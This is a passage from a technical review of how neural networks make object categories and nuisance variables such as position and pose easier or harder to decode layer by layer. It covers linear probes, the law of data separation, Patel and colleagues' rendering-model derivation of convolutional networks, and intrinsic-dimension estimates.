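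Many consecutive layers can also contribute nothing. Alain and Bengio built a digit classifier with 128 fully connected layers, which would normally fail to train, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network then trained, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers.

Inception v3 is a slightly weaker test of the by-product idea than ResNet-50 because it has an auxiliary classifier in the middle of the network. That classifier's loss is part of the training loss, so training directly encourages separability there as well as at the output.

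Alain and Bengio suspected that this pattern comes from something "greedy" in how networks learn, with each layer making as much progress as it can, and they called for further study. Later work has described the pattern more precisely and partly explained it.

### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured how tightly the images of each category cluster at each layer. For a layer's activations x they compute two matrices:

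SS_w = average over images of (x − class mean)(x − class mean)ᵀ

SS_b = average over classes of (class mean − overall mean)(class mean − overall mean)ᵀ

The first describes the variation within classes. The second, in which each class counts in proportion to its number of images, describes the variation between them. They combine the two into a single number, the separation fuzziness:

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

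Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. SS_b usually has no ordinary inverse because, with K classes, the class means span at most K − 1 directions. D is in effect a ratio of noise to signal, and it is small when images lie close to their class mean compared with the distance between classes.

He and Su found that in trained classifiers

D_l ≈ ρˡ D₀

where D_l is the fuzziness after l layers and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Every layer removes about the same fraction of the fuzziness that reaches it, so a plot of log D against depth is a straight line. They trained fully connected networks of 4, 8 and 20 layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, with three training methods. The correlation between log D and layer number was between −0.997 and −1. In one 20-layer network ρ was 0.818, which halves the fuzziness about every three and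 a half layers and leaves some 2% of it after 19.

The same pattern appears in AlexNet and VGG networks, though He and Su describe it as less exact in some convolutional networks. In residual networks it holds from block to block but not from layer to layer. The pattern also depends on training. In a network with random weights, D may grow with depth. Early in training the first layers improve fastest, and the later layers catch up afterward. In a 20-layer network that He and Su trained for 600 passes through the data, the straight line began to appear at about the hundredth pass.

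The law did not appear when He and Su left out batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's activations during training, and it did not hold for the language model BERT. Some networks with good test performance do not follow it either, so a network can classify well without equal steps. The value of ρ depends on the dataset, the architecture and the depth, and the 20-layer networks ended with more fuzziness than the 8-layer ones. Final fuzziness was lowest with 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories.

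Probe accuracy also need not rise steadily with depth when log D falls in a straight line. Suppose one unit holds c + 10g and another holds g, where c is the category (+1 or −1) and g is an unrelated nuisance variable with variance 1. A probe that subtracts ten times the second unit from the first recovers c exactly. But the class means differ only along the first unit, whose variance within each class is 100, so D is 100. If the next layer outputs c alone, D falls to 0 while the probe's accuracy stays at 100%. He and Su also computed D on the training images, whereas probes are scored on held-out images.

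In this example, a purely linear step removes all of the fuzziness. This conflicts with He and Su's argument that nonlinear steps are crucial to the law because linear transformations leave the fuzziness roughly unchanged.

### Compression in deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of matrices, with no ReLUs in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network's layers can still be studied one at a time, and the mathematics is tractable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, prove that such a network can bring the images of each class closer together at every layer.

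An earlier paper, *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023), measured this compression as the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them, Tr(Σ_W)/Tr(Σ_B). This ratio is similar to D but needs no matrix inverse. In addition to compression, Wang and colleagues track discrimination, which measures how distinct the classes are from one another.

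Their proof makes assumptions about both the data and the trained weights:

- There are K classes with n training examples each. The examples are nearly at right angles to one another and nearly of length one, with a deviation θ below 1/4. Each example has more dimensions than there are examples in total.
- The L weight matrices are as small as they can be while still fitting the labels. Neighbouring matrices are balanced, meaning that they have nearly matching strengths, up to an error δ. Each matrix is close to low rank, so it acts strongly along only a few directions and by at most about ε along the rest.

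Under these conditions, each layer multiplies the compression measure by a factor of order ε²/n^(1/L), so the spread within classes shrinks geometrically, as in He and Su's law. Discrimination grows only linearly, with a slope of order (θ + 4δ)/L. The total increase over all L layers is of order θ + 4δ, which is small if the examples start out almost perpendicular and the weights are well balanced.

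Each layer's matrix preserves the directions that distinguish the classes at close to full strength. Differences between members of the same class lie mostly along directions that the matrix shrinks, so they get smaller with every layer.

Raw images do not satisfy the first assumption. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 pixel values per image. Wang and colleagues therefore offer the theory as a model of the later layers of ordinary networks, after nonlinear layers have made the classes separable. To support this, they trained a seven-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10 and a second network whose last four layers were linear. In both networks, probes on the early layers already classified the training images almost perfectly, and the later layers compressed the activations into fewer and fewer dimensions.

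The theory thus explains tighter clusters better than rising probe scores. It assumes a linear classifier can already separate the training examples at the input, and a linear network cannot improve on that. Tighter clusters may still make a probe more accurate on new images, because the probe needs fewer examples to find a good boundary, but the theorem does not cover this.

According to the *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, a model borrowed from mechanics, how much each layer separates the data depends on how much noise there is in training and how nonlinear the network is. In some regimes all layers separate the data equally, and in others the shallow or the deep layers separate it more.

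### Networks whose best layer comes before the output

All the results so far concern the task the network was trained on, or a measure of that task's classes. The results are different when the labels are object categories but the network was trained on another objective.

SimCLR is a self-supervised method: it trains a network on images without human labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph by cropping, recolouring and blurring it, and trains the network to produce similar outputs for copies of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. Researchers using such methods usually attach a small "head" of a few fully connected layers to the main network, or "trunk", and discard the head after training. *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) probed a ResNet-50 trunk and a three-layer head for ImageNet categories. With self-supervised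 training, accuracy was up to about 30 percentage points higher at the end of the trunk than at the end of the head. With ordinary supervised training and the same head, accuracy was highest at the last layer.

This is probably because the head's output must not depend on whatever the alterations change, and some of that information helps tell categories apart. Bordes and colleagues generated pictures from the activations at each layer to see what information they preserved. For a photo of a golden retriever, the pictures generated from the trunk of the SimCLR network still showed a golden retriever, but those generated from the last layers of the head no longer preserved the breed.

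They then kept SimCLR's loss and changed only the pairs it treats as matching. When they paired different photographs of the same ImageNet category, the head gave better ImageNet accuracy than the trunk. Pairing each image with its nearest neighbours in another trained network, which needs no labels, narrowed the gap on several tasks. This is strong evidence that the peak's position depends on how well the training objective matches the probe's labels, rather than on self-supervised training as such.

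Supervised networks show the same dependence. Bordes and colleagues trained one on 250 ImageNet categories, and probes for those categories did best at the end of the head. For random groups of the remaining categories, the best layer was earlier, near the junction of trunk and head. In another network, trained on all of ImageNet, probes did best at the last layer for ImageNet but one layer earlier for Places205 (scenes) and CLEVR (computer-drawn shapes). Corrupting the images also changed the best layer, even when the categories stayed the same. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the error score was 63.3 at the trunk, 58.0 at the first layer of the head and 59.0 at the last.

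Variables other than object identity can be the easiest to decode from the last layer. When Bordes and colleagues trained a network to predict how an object was rotated, a probe decoded rotation best from that layer.

### Vision transformers

Recent studies of vision transformers at first seemed to conflict. One 2025 study found that the last layer was best in most vision models, and that earlier layers were better only in an autoregressive model, which learns by predicting an image piece by piece. Other researchers found that intermediate layers were best in some models trained in other ways, including contrastive models, which learn to pull matching inputs together and push others apart.

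Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, point out that the first study tested its vision models only on ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data. They took a transformer with 86 million parameters, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, and probed it on eleven other datasets. Probes on the later layers still did well on flower photographs, but on noisy versions of CIFAR-10 they did clearly worse than probes on the middle layers. After further training on each dataset in turn, the last layer was the best every time.

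They conclude that the cause is distribution shift, a difference between the training images and the probe images. The evidence in this first paper is partly indirect, because they ranked the datasets by the network's accuracy after the extra training, and a dataset can be difficult even if its images resemble the training images.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in their larger follow-up, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They fitted probes to uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images and tested them on copies with increasing amounts of blur, noise, snow or lost contrast. As the corruption grew, the best probes came from earlier layers, and their advantage over probes on the last block's output, the standard choice, increased.

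The follow-up covers 15 models and 18 datasets. The table gives accuracy at the output of the last block, followed by the best accuracy anywhere in the network, for four models of about 307 million parameters each.

| Model and training | CIFAR-10 photographs | Sketches | Quickdraw doodles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, supervised | 94.9% → 96.1% | 45.1% → 52.4% | 43.5% → 47.6% |
| DINOv2, self-supervised | 99.0% → 99.1% | 73.9% → 76.7% | 59.6% → 68.0% |
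| DINOv3, self-supervised | 98.8% → 98.9% | 77.4% → 78.8% | 61.0% → 68.0% |
| AIMv2, autoregressive | 98.1% → 98.4% | 79.4% → 80.4% | 60.7% → 67.6% |

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are trained without category labels, yet almost no earlier layer beats their last block for decoding object identity in ordinary photographs. For doodles, an earlier layer works better than the last block in all four models.

Only part of the gain comes from moving to an earlier layer. Odonnat and colleagues searched eight points inside every block, across all layers, and chose the best point by its test score, which inflates the gain. The best point was most often the activation inside the last block's feedforward network, the small fully connected part of a transformer block. This activation usually has more units than the block's output, so a probe has more features to combine. When they changed only the layer and kept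 probing block outputs, they recovered 32% of the gain on average. For most photographs, accuracy does peak before the last layer, but the advantage is modest.

### Other objectives

If a network is trained to reproduce its input, there is less reason to expect categories to be easiest to decode at the last layer. iGPT is a transformer trained to predict images one pixel at a time, so its last layers have to turn its internal representation back into pixel values. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) trained probes to identify the type of texture from an early, a middle and a deep layer of several networks. Accuracy was highest at the middle layer in iGPT and at the deep layer in the others. Only three layers were probed per network, so the results locate the peak very roughly.

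Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* that the amount of task-relevant information rises and falls irregularly across the layers of several kinds of large pretrained models. In language models, the best layer for classifying texts is often well before the last one. In the nine language models that Odonnat and colleagues tested, it was between about 50% and 70% of the way through.

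Object identity can become easier to decode with depth even when a network is trained without labels. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) measured how well the ten MNIST digits separate in deep belief networks, which learn to model their input one layer at a time, without labels. Separation improved consistently over tens of layers. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* describes a rule by which each layer adjusts its own weights without labels or an error signal from the output. The rule encourages activations to stay predictable from one moment to the next while remaining varied and uncorrelated. A linear readout of object identity improved with depth and then levelled off. Disabling any part of the rule stopped the improvement, and the readout got worse when the images were shuffled so that successive views no longer tended to show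 the same object.

Object identity becomes easier to decode with depth in these networks because the structure they learn happens to match object categories. Digits form natural clusters, and successive views usually show the same object. In SimCLR's head, where the match is poorer, object categories become harder to decode. In supervised classifiers, the trained categories become easier to decode at almost every layer, on images like those used in training. No comparable rule holds for object identity under other objectives, or for other labels in the same classifier.

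## Where did the claim that nuisance information rises and then falls come from?

The claim comes from a theory of why convolutional networks have the structure they do, which Patel and colleagues published as a Rice University technical report in April 2015. They started from a model of how images arise, worked out how to recognise objects under that model, and arrived at the operations of a convolutional network. The probe experiment tested one prediction of this theory and takes up one paragraph and one figure of the report.

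### From a rendering model to one layer

In the rendering model, each object class c under each nuisance setting g has a template μ_cg, the noise-free picture R(c, g). An actual image is a template plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every pixel. The probability of an image I then depends only on its squared distance from the template:

ln p(I | c, g) = −‖I − μ_cg‖² / 2σ² + constant

Expanding the square produces a term in ‖I‖², which is the same for every template and so can't affect the choice between them. What remains is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. If π_c and π_g are the prior probabilities of the class and the nuisance setting, the best class is

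ĉ = argmax_c max_g (w_cg · I + b_cg)

with w_cg = μ_cg / σ² and b_cg = −‖μ_cg‖² / 2σ² + ln(π_c π_g). The 2015 report prints b_cg without its minus sign. Patel, Nguyen and Baraniuk (2016) put it back in *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning*, the conference version of the work.

Each product w_cg · I measures how well the image matches one template, and the inner maximum keeps the best match over all nuisance settings. If g is position, the templates for a class are shifted copies of each other. Computing all the matches is then a convolution, which slides one filter across the image, and keeping the largest match is max pooling.

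For example, take a row of four pixels with values 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and two classes, a bar with template (1, 1) and an edge with template (1, −1). Let σ² = 1 and let all classes and positions be equally likely, so the constants b_cg are equal and can be ignored.

| Template | Pixels 1–2 | Pixels 2–3 | Pixels 3–4 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar (1, 1) | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Edge (1, −1) | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

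The classifier chooses the bar. The row of matches also shows that the bar is at pixels 3–4, but the layer passes on only the maximum, 2.0, which would be the same wherever the bar was. Pooling therefore finds the bar's position and discards it in the same step.

The ReLU comes from one more nuisance variable, a switch a that is 1 if the template appears in a patch of the image and 0 if it doesn't. The larger of 1 × (w_cg · I + b_cg) and 0 × (w_cg · I + b_cg) is ReLU(w_cg · I + b_cg). Here Patel and colleagues assume that each switch is on or off at random, independently of the others. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, because in a real scene two neighbouring objects can't both fill the same patch.

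### Stacking the layers

A single layer of this kind needs a template for every combination of pose, position, lighting and so on, which is far too many. Patel and colleagues therefore split g into levels, from coarse to fine. To render a face, the model first picks the person and the overall pose. The next level adds details such as a left eye, its location and whether it is open, and a lower one adds the length of the eyelashes. They compare this to Henri Matisse's *The Back Series*, four sculptures of a woman's back that become steadily more abstract. In symbols,

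μ(c, g) = Λ₁(g₁) Λ₂(g₂) … Λ_L(g_L) μ(c)

where μ(c) is an abstract template for the class and each matrix Λ adds one level of detail. With ten levels and ten options at each, a one-layer model needs ten billion templates per class, while the layered model needs only 100 matrices, which all the classes share.

To classify an image, one has to maximise μ(c)ᵀ Λ_L(g_L)ᵀ … Λ₁(g₁)ᵀ I over every g. Only the last matrix in this product depends on g₁, so one can maximise over g₁ first, call the result I₁, then maximise over g₂, and so on up to the class:

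I_{l+1} = max over g_{l+1} of Λ_{l+1}(g_{l+1})ᵀ I_l = MaxPool(ReLU(Conv(I_l)))

Each step is one layer of a convolutional network.

Maximising in stages relies on the rule max(ab, ac) = a × max(b, c), which requires that a is not negative. With a = −1, b = 1 and c = 2, the left side is −1 and the right side is −2. The 2015 report mentions this condition in a footnote. In the 2016 version, Patel and colleagues explicitly assume that the partly rendered templates contain no negative values, and also assume that all full templates have the same length. *A Bayesian Perspective of Convolutional Neural Networks through a Deconvolutional Generative Model* (2018), a later paper from the same group, keeps the assumption about negative values.

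The network has as many layers as the rendering model has levels of abstraction. The number of levels is an assumption about how images arise, so the derivation does not show how many levels real images have. In a patent from the same group, *Automated Compilation of Probabilistic Task Description into Executable Neural Network Specification*, Patel and Baraniuk (2020) complain that engineers choose the number of layers by intuition and trial and error, and propose to derive a network's structure from a model of the data.

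The model still differs from a real network because its templates fix the weights and constants, whereas a real network can learn any values for them. To remove this difference, Patel and colleagues drop the constraints and train the network directly to predict the class. They argue that this works better when the rendering model is wrong and there are plenty of labelled images. But once the weights are free, the derivation does not guarantee that the trained filters correspond to actual poses or positions, so this has to be tested by experiment.

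### The prediction and the test

Patel and colleagues predicted that training a network only to name objects would "inevitably" teach it the nuisance variables too. They reasoned that the max-pooling units have to learn these variables to marginalise over them. Their prediction did not include how nuisance information would change from layer to layer.

They also cited images that other researchers had made by searching for the input that most strongly activates a trained network's output for a category such as "goose". These images showed several geese in different poses. The rendering model accounts for this because each patch of the image can raise the score by matching a template, and different patches may match different poses. The images are good evidence that the network accepts many poses of a goose, but not that any layer encodes which pose is present.

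Patel and colleagues tested that more directly with probes. They trained a five-layer max-out network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums of its inputs. The training images were computer renderings, so the researchers controlled the pose, location and lighting of every object. They then measured how accurately the probes could classify object identity and each nuisance variable from each layer's activations.

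The figure has two charts, one for images of planes and one for "naturalistic objects". Both show accuracy for identity, slant and tilt (two angles that describe orientation), and horizontal and vertical location. The planes chart also includes depth location (distance from the viewer) and a variable labelled "energy", which appears to be the lighting.

Accuracy for identity rose with depth. According to the caption, accuracy for the nuisance variables slant, tilt, left–right location and depth location rose and then fell. The caption doesn't indicate whether vertical location and lighting followed the same pattern.

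Patel and colleagues interpret the rising part of the curve as disentangling, in which the network separates the variation into independent parameters, and the falling part as marginalising. Both interpretations go beyond what the probes measured. Rising scores don't establish disentangling, because two variables can both become easier to read while their directions overlap. Falling scores fit marginalising, especially in a network that takes the maximum so many times, but they could also mean that the variable is now encoded in a form that a linear probe can't read as well.

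### The claim about depth

Patel and colleagues conclude from these charts that "the more nuisance variables, the more layers are required to disentangle the factors". They call this "strong evidence that depth is necessary", and add that more depth is needed as the classes and the nuisance variation become more complex.

The claim that more nuisance variables need more layers is based on two charts, one with six nuisance variables and one with four. The charts also show different objects, which could account for any difference between the curves. The two sets of images may not even differ in how many things vary, because depth and lighting may have varied in the second set without being plotted.

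A more basic problem with the broader claim that depth is necessary is that every network in the experiment had five layers. The charts show how those five layers split the processing, but a shallower network might have split it differently.

### What the published account leaves out

The 2015 report gives the results only as charts, with few details of the method. Several of the missing details could change the shape of a probe curve.

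| Not reported | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How many values each nuisance variable could take | Accuracy for an angle or location requires dividing it into classes, and their number sets the chance level |
| Whether "layer 0" is the pixels or the first trained layer | A rise from the pixels means that the network made a variable easier to read; a rise from the first layer may only recover what that layer obscured |
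| The width of each layer, and whether the probes read whole feature maps or averages | Wider layers give a probe more to work with, and averaging can hide position |
| The type of probe and how strongly it was regularised | A fixed penalty constrains the probe more at some layers than at others |
| Whether the test images showed new objects | With familiar objects, a probe can learn how each one looks from each side |

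There is also no baseline from an untrained network, which is the most serious omission for the prediction. Without one, the charts show that information about the nuisance variables was present, but not that the network learned it.

The report also doesn't mention repeated runs. Each curve has only five points, so a peak can depend on one or two of them, and the curve for a second network with different starting weights might have peaked elsewhere or not at all. The researchers didn't alter the nuisance information inside the network, so the experiment doesn't show whether recognition depended on it.

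### The 2016 version

The conference paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference then called NIPS. It keeps the experiment and repeats the claim about depth word for word. The changes are small. It drops "inevitably" from the prediction, changes the example objects from cars and planes to cars and cats, and describes the information as "linearly decodable" instead of "linearly separable".

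The paper prints only one chart, which weakens the argument because readers can no longer see the comparison behind the statement that more nuisance variables require more layers. The caption no longer mentions an inverted U, and the explanation of the rise as disentangling and the fall as marginalising is also gone. An appendix describes the networks that Patel and colleagues trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, but not the network they probed.

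The peer reviewers seem not to have examined the experiment. None of the five mentions it in NIPS's published reviews of *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (2016). Three objected that the paper used only MNIST, so the experiment on rendered images was either missing from the manuscript they saw or easy to overlook. One asked for a dataset with clearer nuisance variables and for evidence that successive levels of the model add finer detail. The same reviewer doubted the assumption that images are almost noise-free, which justifies taking a maximum over g instead of a sum, and noted that popular networks don't match the derived sequence of operations. VGG, for example, applies several convolutions in a row before pooling.

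Another reviewer asked for more experiments on the advantage of stacking layers. The published paper contains some, separate from the probes. With all 60,000 MNIST training labels, an ordinary convolutional network with one layer misclassified 1.30% of test digits, and one with five layers misclassified 0.81%. The gap was much larger when Patel and colleagues trained their own rendering models with only 100 labelled digits and many unlabelled ones. The one-layer model misclassified 14.47% of test digits, and the five-layer model 3.50%. These comparisons test the effect of depth more directly than the probe curves do, because they vary the number of layers. However, the one-layer rendering model also follows an older network design than the five-layer one, and none of the comparisons varies the number of nuisance variables.

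## Why would nuisance information rise before it falls?

A network may have to compute an object's position before it can identify the object, and may not need the position afterwards. Position would then become easier to decode at first and harder later, without any layer adding information. An example small enough to check by hand shows how this can happen and how easily it can fail to.

### Two objects on a ring of five pixels

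Five pixels form a ring, so the fifth is next to the first. Object A at position i lights pixels i and i + 1. Object B lights pixels i and i + 2. The two lit pixels are either both +1 or both −1, and this sign is the object's polarity. The other three pixels are 0. Two objects, five positions and two polarities make 20 images, all equally likely. The task is to name the object, so position and polarity are nuisance variables. The 20 images are the whole population, so there is no need to hold any out.

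Polarity is easy to read from the pixels. They add up to 2 or −2, so a linear probe gets 100% accuracy. Identity and position are harder because every image x has a negative, −x, that shows the same object in the same place.

A linear probe for object identity can get at most 75% of the images right. It computes w·x + b and outputs A if the result is positive and B otherwise. An image and its negative score b + w·x and b − w·x, which average to b. If b is positive, at least one of the two scores is positive, so the probe outputs A at least once for every pair. Five of the ten pairs show object B, so it makes at least five mistakes on the 20 images. If b is negative, the same argument applies with A and B swapped, and the limit also holds when b = 0.

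The probe can't quite reach 75%, which would require |wᵢ + wᵢ₊₁| ≤ b for every A and |wᵢ + wᵢ₊₂| > b for every B. The ring has five B sums, an odd number, so two consecutive ones must have the same sign, and their total exceeds 2b in absolute value. But the same four weights also make up two A sums, whose total can't exceed 2b in absolute value. The best possible score is therefore 70%, and the weights 9, −7, 3, 1, −5 with b = 5 achieve it.

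A linear probe for position computes five scores, wₖ·x + bₖ, and picks the largest. To get both x and −x right at position k, score k must be the highest for both images. Adding the two inequalities that compare k with another position m cancels the weights and leaves bₖ > bₘ. So the probe can get both members of a pair right only at the position with the largest constant (ties can't help more than one position). Each position has four images, which form two pairs. The probe can therefore get at most four images right at that position and two at each of the other four, which makes 12 of 20, or 60%. A suitable choice of weights reaches this limit.

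Now add a layer of 20 pair detectors. Each of the ten possible pairs of pixels gets two ReLU units, one per polarity:

ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1) and ReLU(−xᵢ − xⱼ − 1)

If the image lights exactly that pair with the right polarity, the unit outputs 2 − 1 = 1. If only one of the two pixels matches, it outputs ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. Every image therefore activates exactly one unit, which corresponds to one combination of object, position and polarity, so a linear probe can read all three variables perfectly. The last layer has two units. One takes the maximum over the ten A detectors, and the other takes the maximum over the ten B detectors.

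| Layer | Units | Identity | Position | Polarity | Information about the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 5 | 70% | 60% | 100% | 4.3 bits |
| Pair detectors | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4.3 bits |
| Maximum per object | 2 | 100% | 20% | 50% | 1 bit |

Linear probe accuracy for position rises with depth and then falls to chance. Accuracy for polarity never rises, because a linear probe can already read polarity from the pixels. The information about the image stays level and then drops; the data processing inequality rules out a rise.

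Part of the rise comes from the extra width. With one unit per image, a probe could also perfectly fit random labels for the 20 images, so a control task would give this layer a selectivity of zero. The network still needs something like these detectors, because it can't separate A from B with a single weighted sum of the pixels.

### Neither the rise nor the fall is inevitable

The network could also solve the same task with only the ten A detectors, by outputting B when none is active. It would still classify every object correctly. But all the B images would produce the same activations, all zeros, so a position probe would get ten A images and two B images right, or 60%, the same as from the pixels. Polarity accuracy would fall from 100% to 75% and then to 50%. The network would still check every position, so a flat curve for position does not mean the network ignores position.

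The fall can also disappear. With all 20 detectors, a linear output that gives each A detector a weight of +1 and each B detector a weight of −1 classifies perfectly without taking any maximum. Probe accuracy for position then stays at 100% in the last hidden layer. The training loss depends only on the output, so once the network has compensated for position, the loss doesn't reward keeping it or directly penalize it. Whether position fades depends on other things, such as pooling or a narrow layer.

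Networks may build simple features in order to build more complex ones. *Prune and distill* (Muratore, Tafazoli et al., 2022) describes a sequence in which contrast is used to build edges, edges to build corners, and corners to build shapes. It suggests that once a layer has used a feature, sensitivity to it may become useless or even harmful in later layers, so the network discards it. If so, information about different nuisance variables should peak at different depths, in each case shortly before the network compensates for that variable. Information about a variable that is already a linear function of the pixels should only fall.

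Their measurements in VGG-16 fit this. Information about the average brightness of an image patch, which is a weighted sum of its pixels, fell from layer to layer. Information about contrast peaked at the third convolutional layer, and information about the orientation of edges and corners peaked at the fifth. These are averages over single units, so probe curves for whole layers need not have the same shape.

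Pose should peak later than any of these, if it peaks at all. In the rendering model of Patel and colleagues, the network removes fine details first and overall pose last. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, found a similar order in ResNet-50 with a different method. They searched for images that changed the activations of one layer as much as possible while leaving the output for a category, such as "cup", nearly unchanged. The images differed mainly in brightness and contrast when they maximised the change in the pixels, in texture when they used a middle layer, and in pose when they used a late layer. Late layers therefore still respond to pose, and the rest of the network compensates for it. The method doesn't measure how well a probe could decode pose at any layer, so it is better evidence for the order in which the network removes nuisances than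 for where pose information peaks.

### The hump in intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a network's activations also rises and then falls with depth, but this is not necessarily the same phenomenon as the rise and fall in nuisance information. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of activations locally. If a mug turns on a table and nothing else changes, the activations for its images lie along a curve, so their intrinsic dimension is one, even in a layer with thousands of units.

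Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated it with a method called TwoNN, which uses each point's two nearest neighbours. Let μ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. If the points are spread evenly enough over a surface of dimension d, the probability density of μ is d·μ^−(d+1), and the best estimate from N points is

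d = N / Σ ln μ

On a line, ln μ averages 1, so the second neighbour is typically much farther away than the first. In a hundred dimensions, it averages 0.01, and the two neighbours are almost equally far away. Dimension estimates above about 20 tend to be too low.

They applied this to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using 500 images from each of seven categories. The estimated dimension rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked at 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. On a larger sample drawn from all categories, the dimension in the last hidden layer was between 12 and 25. Networks with lower values there made fewer errors on new images (the correlation between dimension and error was 0.94). In an untrained VGG-16, the dimension stayed almost constant across layers.

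Ansuini and colleagues used MNIST's handwritten digits to test one explanation for the initial rise in dimension. A small network trained on the original images had shown no such rise. They added a random amount of brightness to each image, the same for all its pixels and up to a hundred times the normal range. Distances between images then depended mostly on brightness, so the images looked almost like points on a line, and their estimated dimension dropped from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on the altered images still got about 98% right, but the dimension now rose over the early layers before falling. The explanation is that these layers removed the brightness differences, which made the other variation visible again.

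So the dimension can rise because the network is removing a nuisance variable. Brightness is easiest to decode from the pixels, where a probe only has to average them, and the estimated dimension is lowest there. Ansuini and colleagues didn't probe for brightness in the hidden layers, but if their explanation is right, probe accuracy for brightness should fall while the dimension rises. Muratore and colleagues offer the same explanation for larger networks, and found a similar rise and fall in dimension in recordings from the visual cortex of rats.

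There are other reasons not to treat a hump in dimension as a hump in nuisance information. Dimension counts every kind of variation, including differences that help to identify the object. It also doesn't measure the format of that information. The crumpled face manifolds of DiCarlo and Cox have the same number of dimensions before and after untangling, yet a linear probe does far better on the flat version. A layer could also lose position and make pose readable instead, without any change in dimension.

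#### Does the dimension really rise?

Strictly speaking, nuisance information cannot rise from one layer to the next, because of the data processing inequality. Similarly, *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the true intrinsic dimension never increases between layers if each layer is Lipschitz, meaning it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Convolutions, ReLUs, pooling and the usual normalisation steps all satisfy this. Estimates of intrinsic dimension that rise between layers therefore do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

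Schulte and Rügamer found that in three language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts over the early layers, so their ratios moved towards one and the estimated dimension went up. In both language and vision models, the estimates also followed a measure of how evenly the variance of the activations is spread over directions. They conclude that the hump in estimated dimension probably reflects this spread.

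The brightness experiment fits them fairly well. Adding brightness to the digits greatly stretches one direction without removing any of the others, so the true dimension doesn't drop to 3. When the network shrinks that direction again, the variance becomes more even and the estimate rises again. Similarly, the 20 isolated points in the five-pixel network have a true dimension of zero at every layer, but the number of directions in which they vary goes from 5 to 19 and then to 1.

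But variance spread may not explain everything. When Ansuini and colleagues counted the directions needed to cover 90% of the variance in VGG-16, the curve had much the same shape before and after training, whereas the TwoNN curve changed shape. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports a related mismatch in the attention heads of vision transformers, where the TwoNN estimate rises over roughly the first half of the network and then falls, while a linear estimate keeps rising.

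The hump is easy to reproduce. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) finds it in AlexNet, VGG-16 and two ResNets with three different estimators. But all three estimators use distances to neighbours, so their agreement doesn't resolve Schulte and Rügamer's objection. The peak comes much later in the 12-layer transformer of *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-II* (2026), at layer 8, than in the convolutional networks.

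In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), the estimated dimension of convolutional networks' representations only falls with depth on artificial data built from a hierarchy of features. We would expect this if the early rise seen on other data depends on the input having a few dominant, irrelevant directions. In that case, dimension should peak soon after the network has removed those directions. We can't infer from this explanation where information about position or pose should peak.

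### Invariance as minimal information

Achille and Soatto approach the fall from information theory. They call a representation z of an image x sufficient for a task y if it keeps all the information that x has about y. It is minimal if it holds as little information about x as any sufficient representation can. For a sufficient representation and any nuisance variable n, they prove that

I(z; n) ≤ I(z; x) − I(x; y)

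where I is mutual information. The right-hand side is whatever the representation holds beyond the answer. For tasks in which the image determines the answer, some nuisance variable always reaches this limit exactly. A sufficient representation is therefore as insensitive to nuisance variables as possible if and only if it is minimal.

In the five-pixel example, the pixels hold 4.3 bits about the image. One bit is identity, and the other 3.3 bits are the nuisance variables, position and polarity. The last layer holds only the identity bit.

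Achille and Soatto also show why depth might help. If the last layer of a chain is sufficient, it is at least as insensitive to nuisance variables as every layer before it. A bottleneck between two layers, such as a pooling step or added noise, tightens the limit on nuisance information. They warn that more layers are not always better, because the theorem assumes that training has succeeded, and very deep networks are harder to train.

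On this account, nuisance information is highest at the input, for every nuisance variable and every network. The account can explain a fall but not a rise, because mutual information doesn't depend on whether a linear probe can read it. It doesn't guarantee a fall either, since the invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues classifies well even though its layers before the final averaging step are far from minimal. Something besides the task has to push a network towards minimality, and the most prominent proposal was that ordinary training does this by itself.

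### Does training compress information?

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on patterns of 12 binary inputs representing points on a sphere. Rotating the points did not change the correct answer, so rotation was a nuisance variable. The 4,096 possible patterns fell into 64 groups, each containing the rotated versions of one pattern, and the group alone determined the correct answer.

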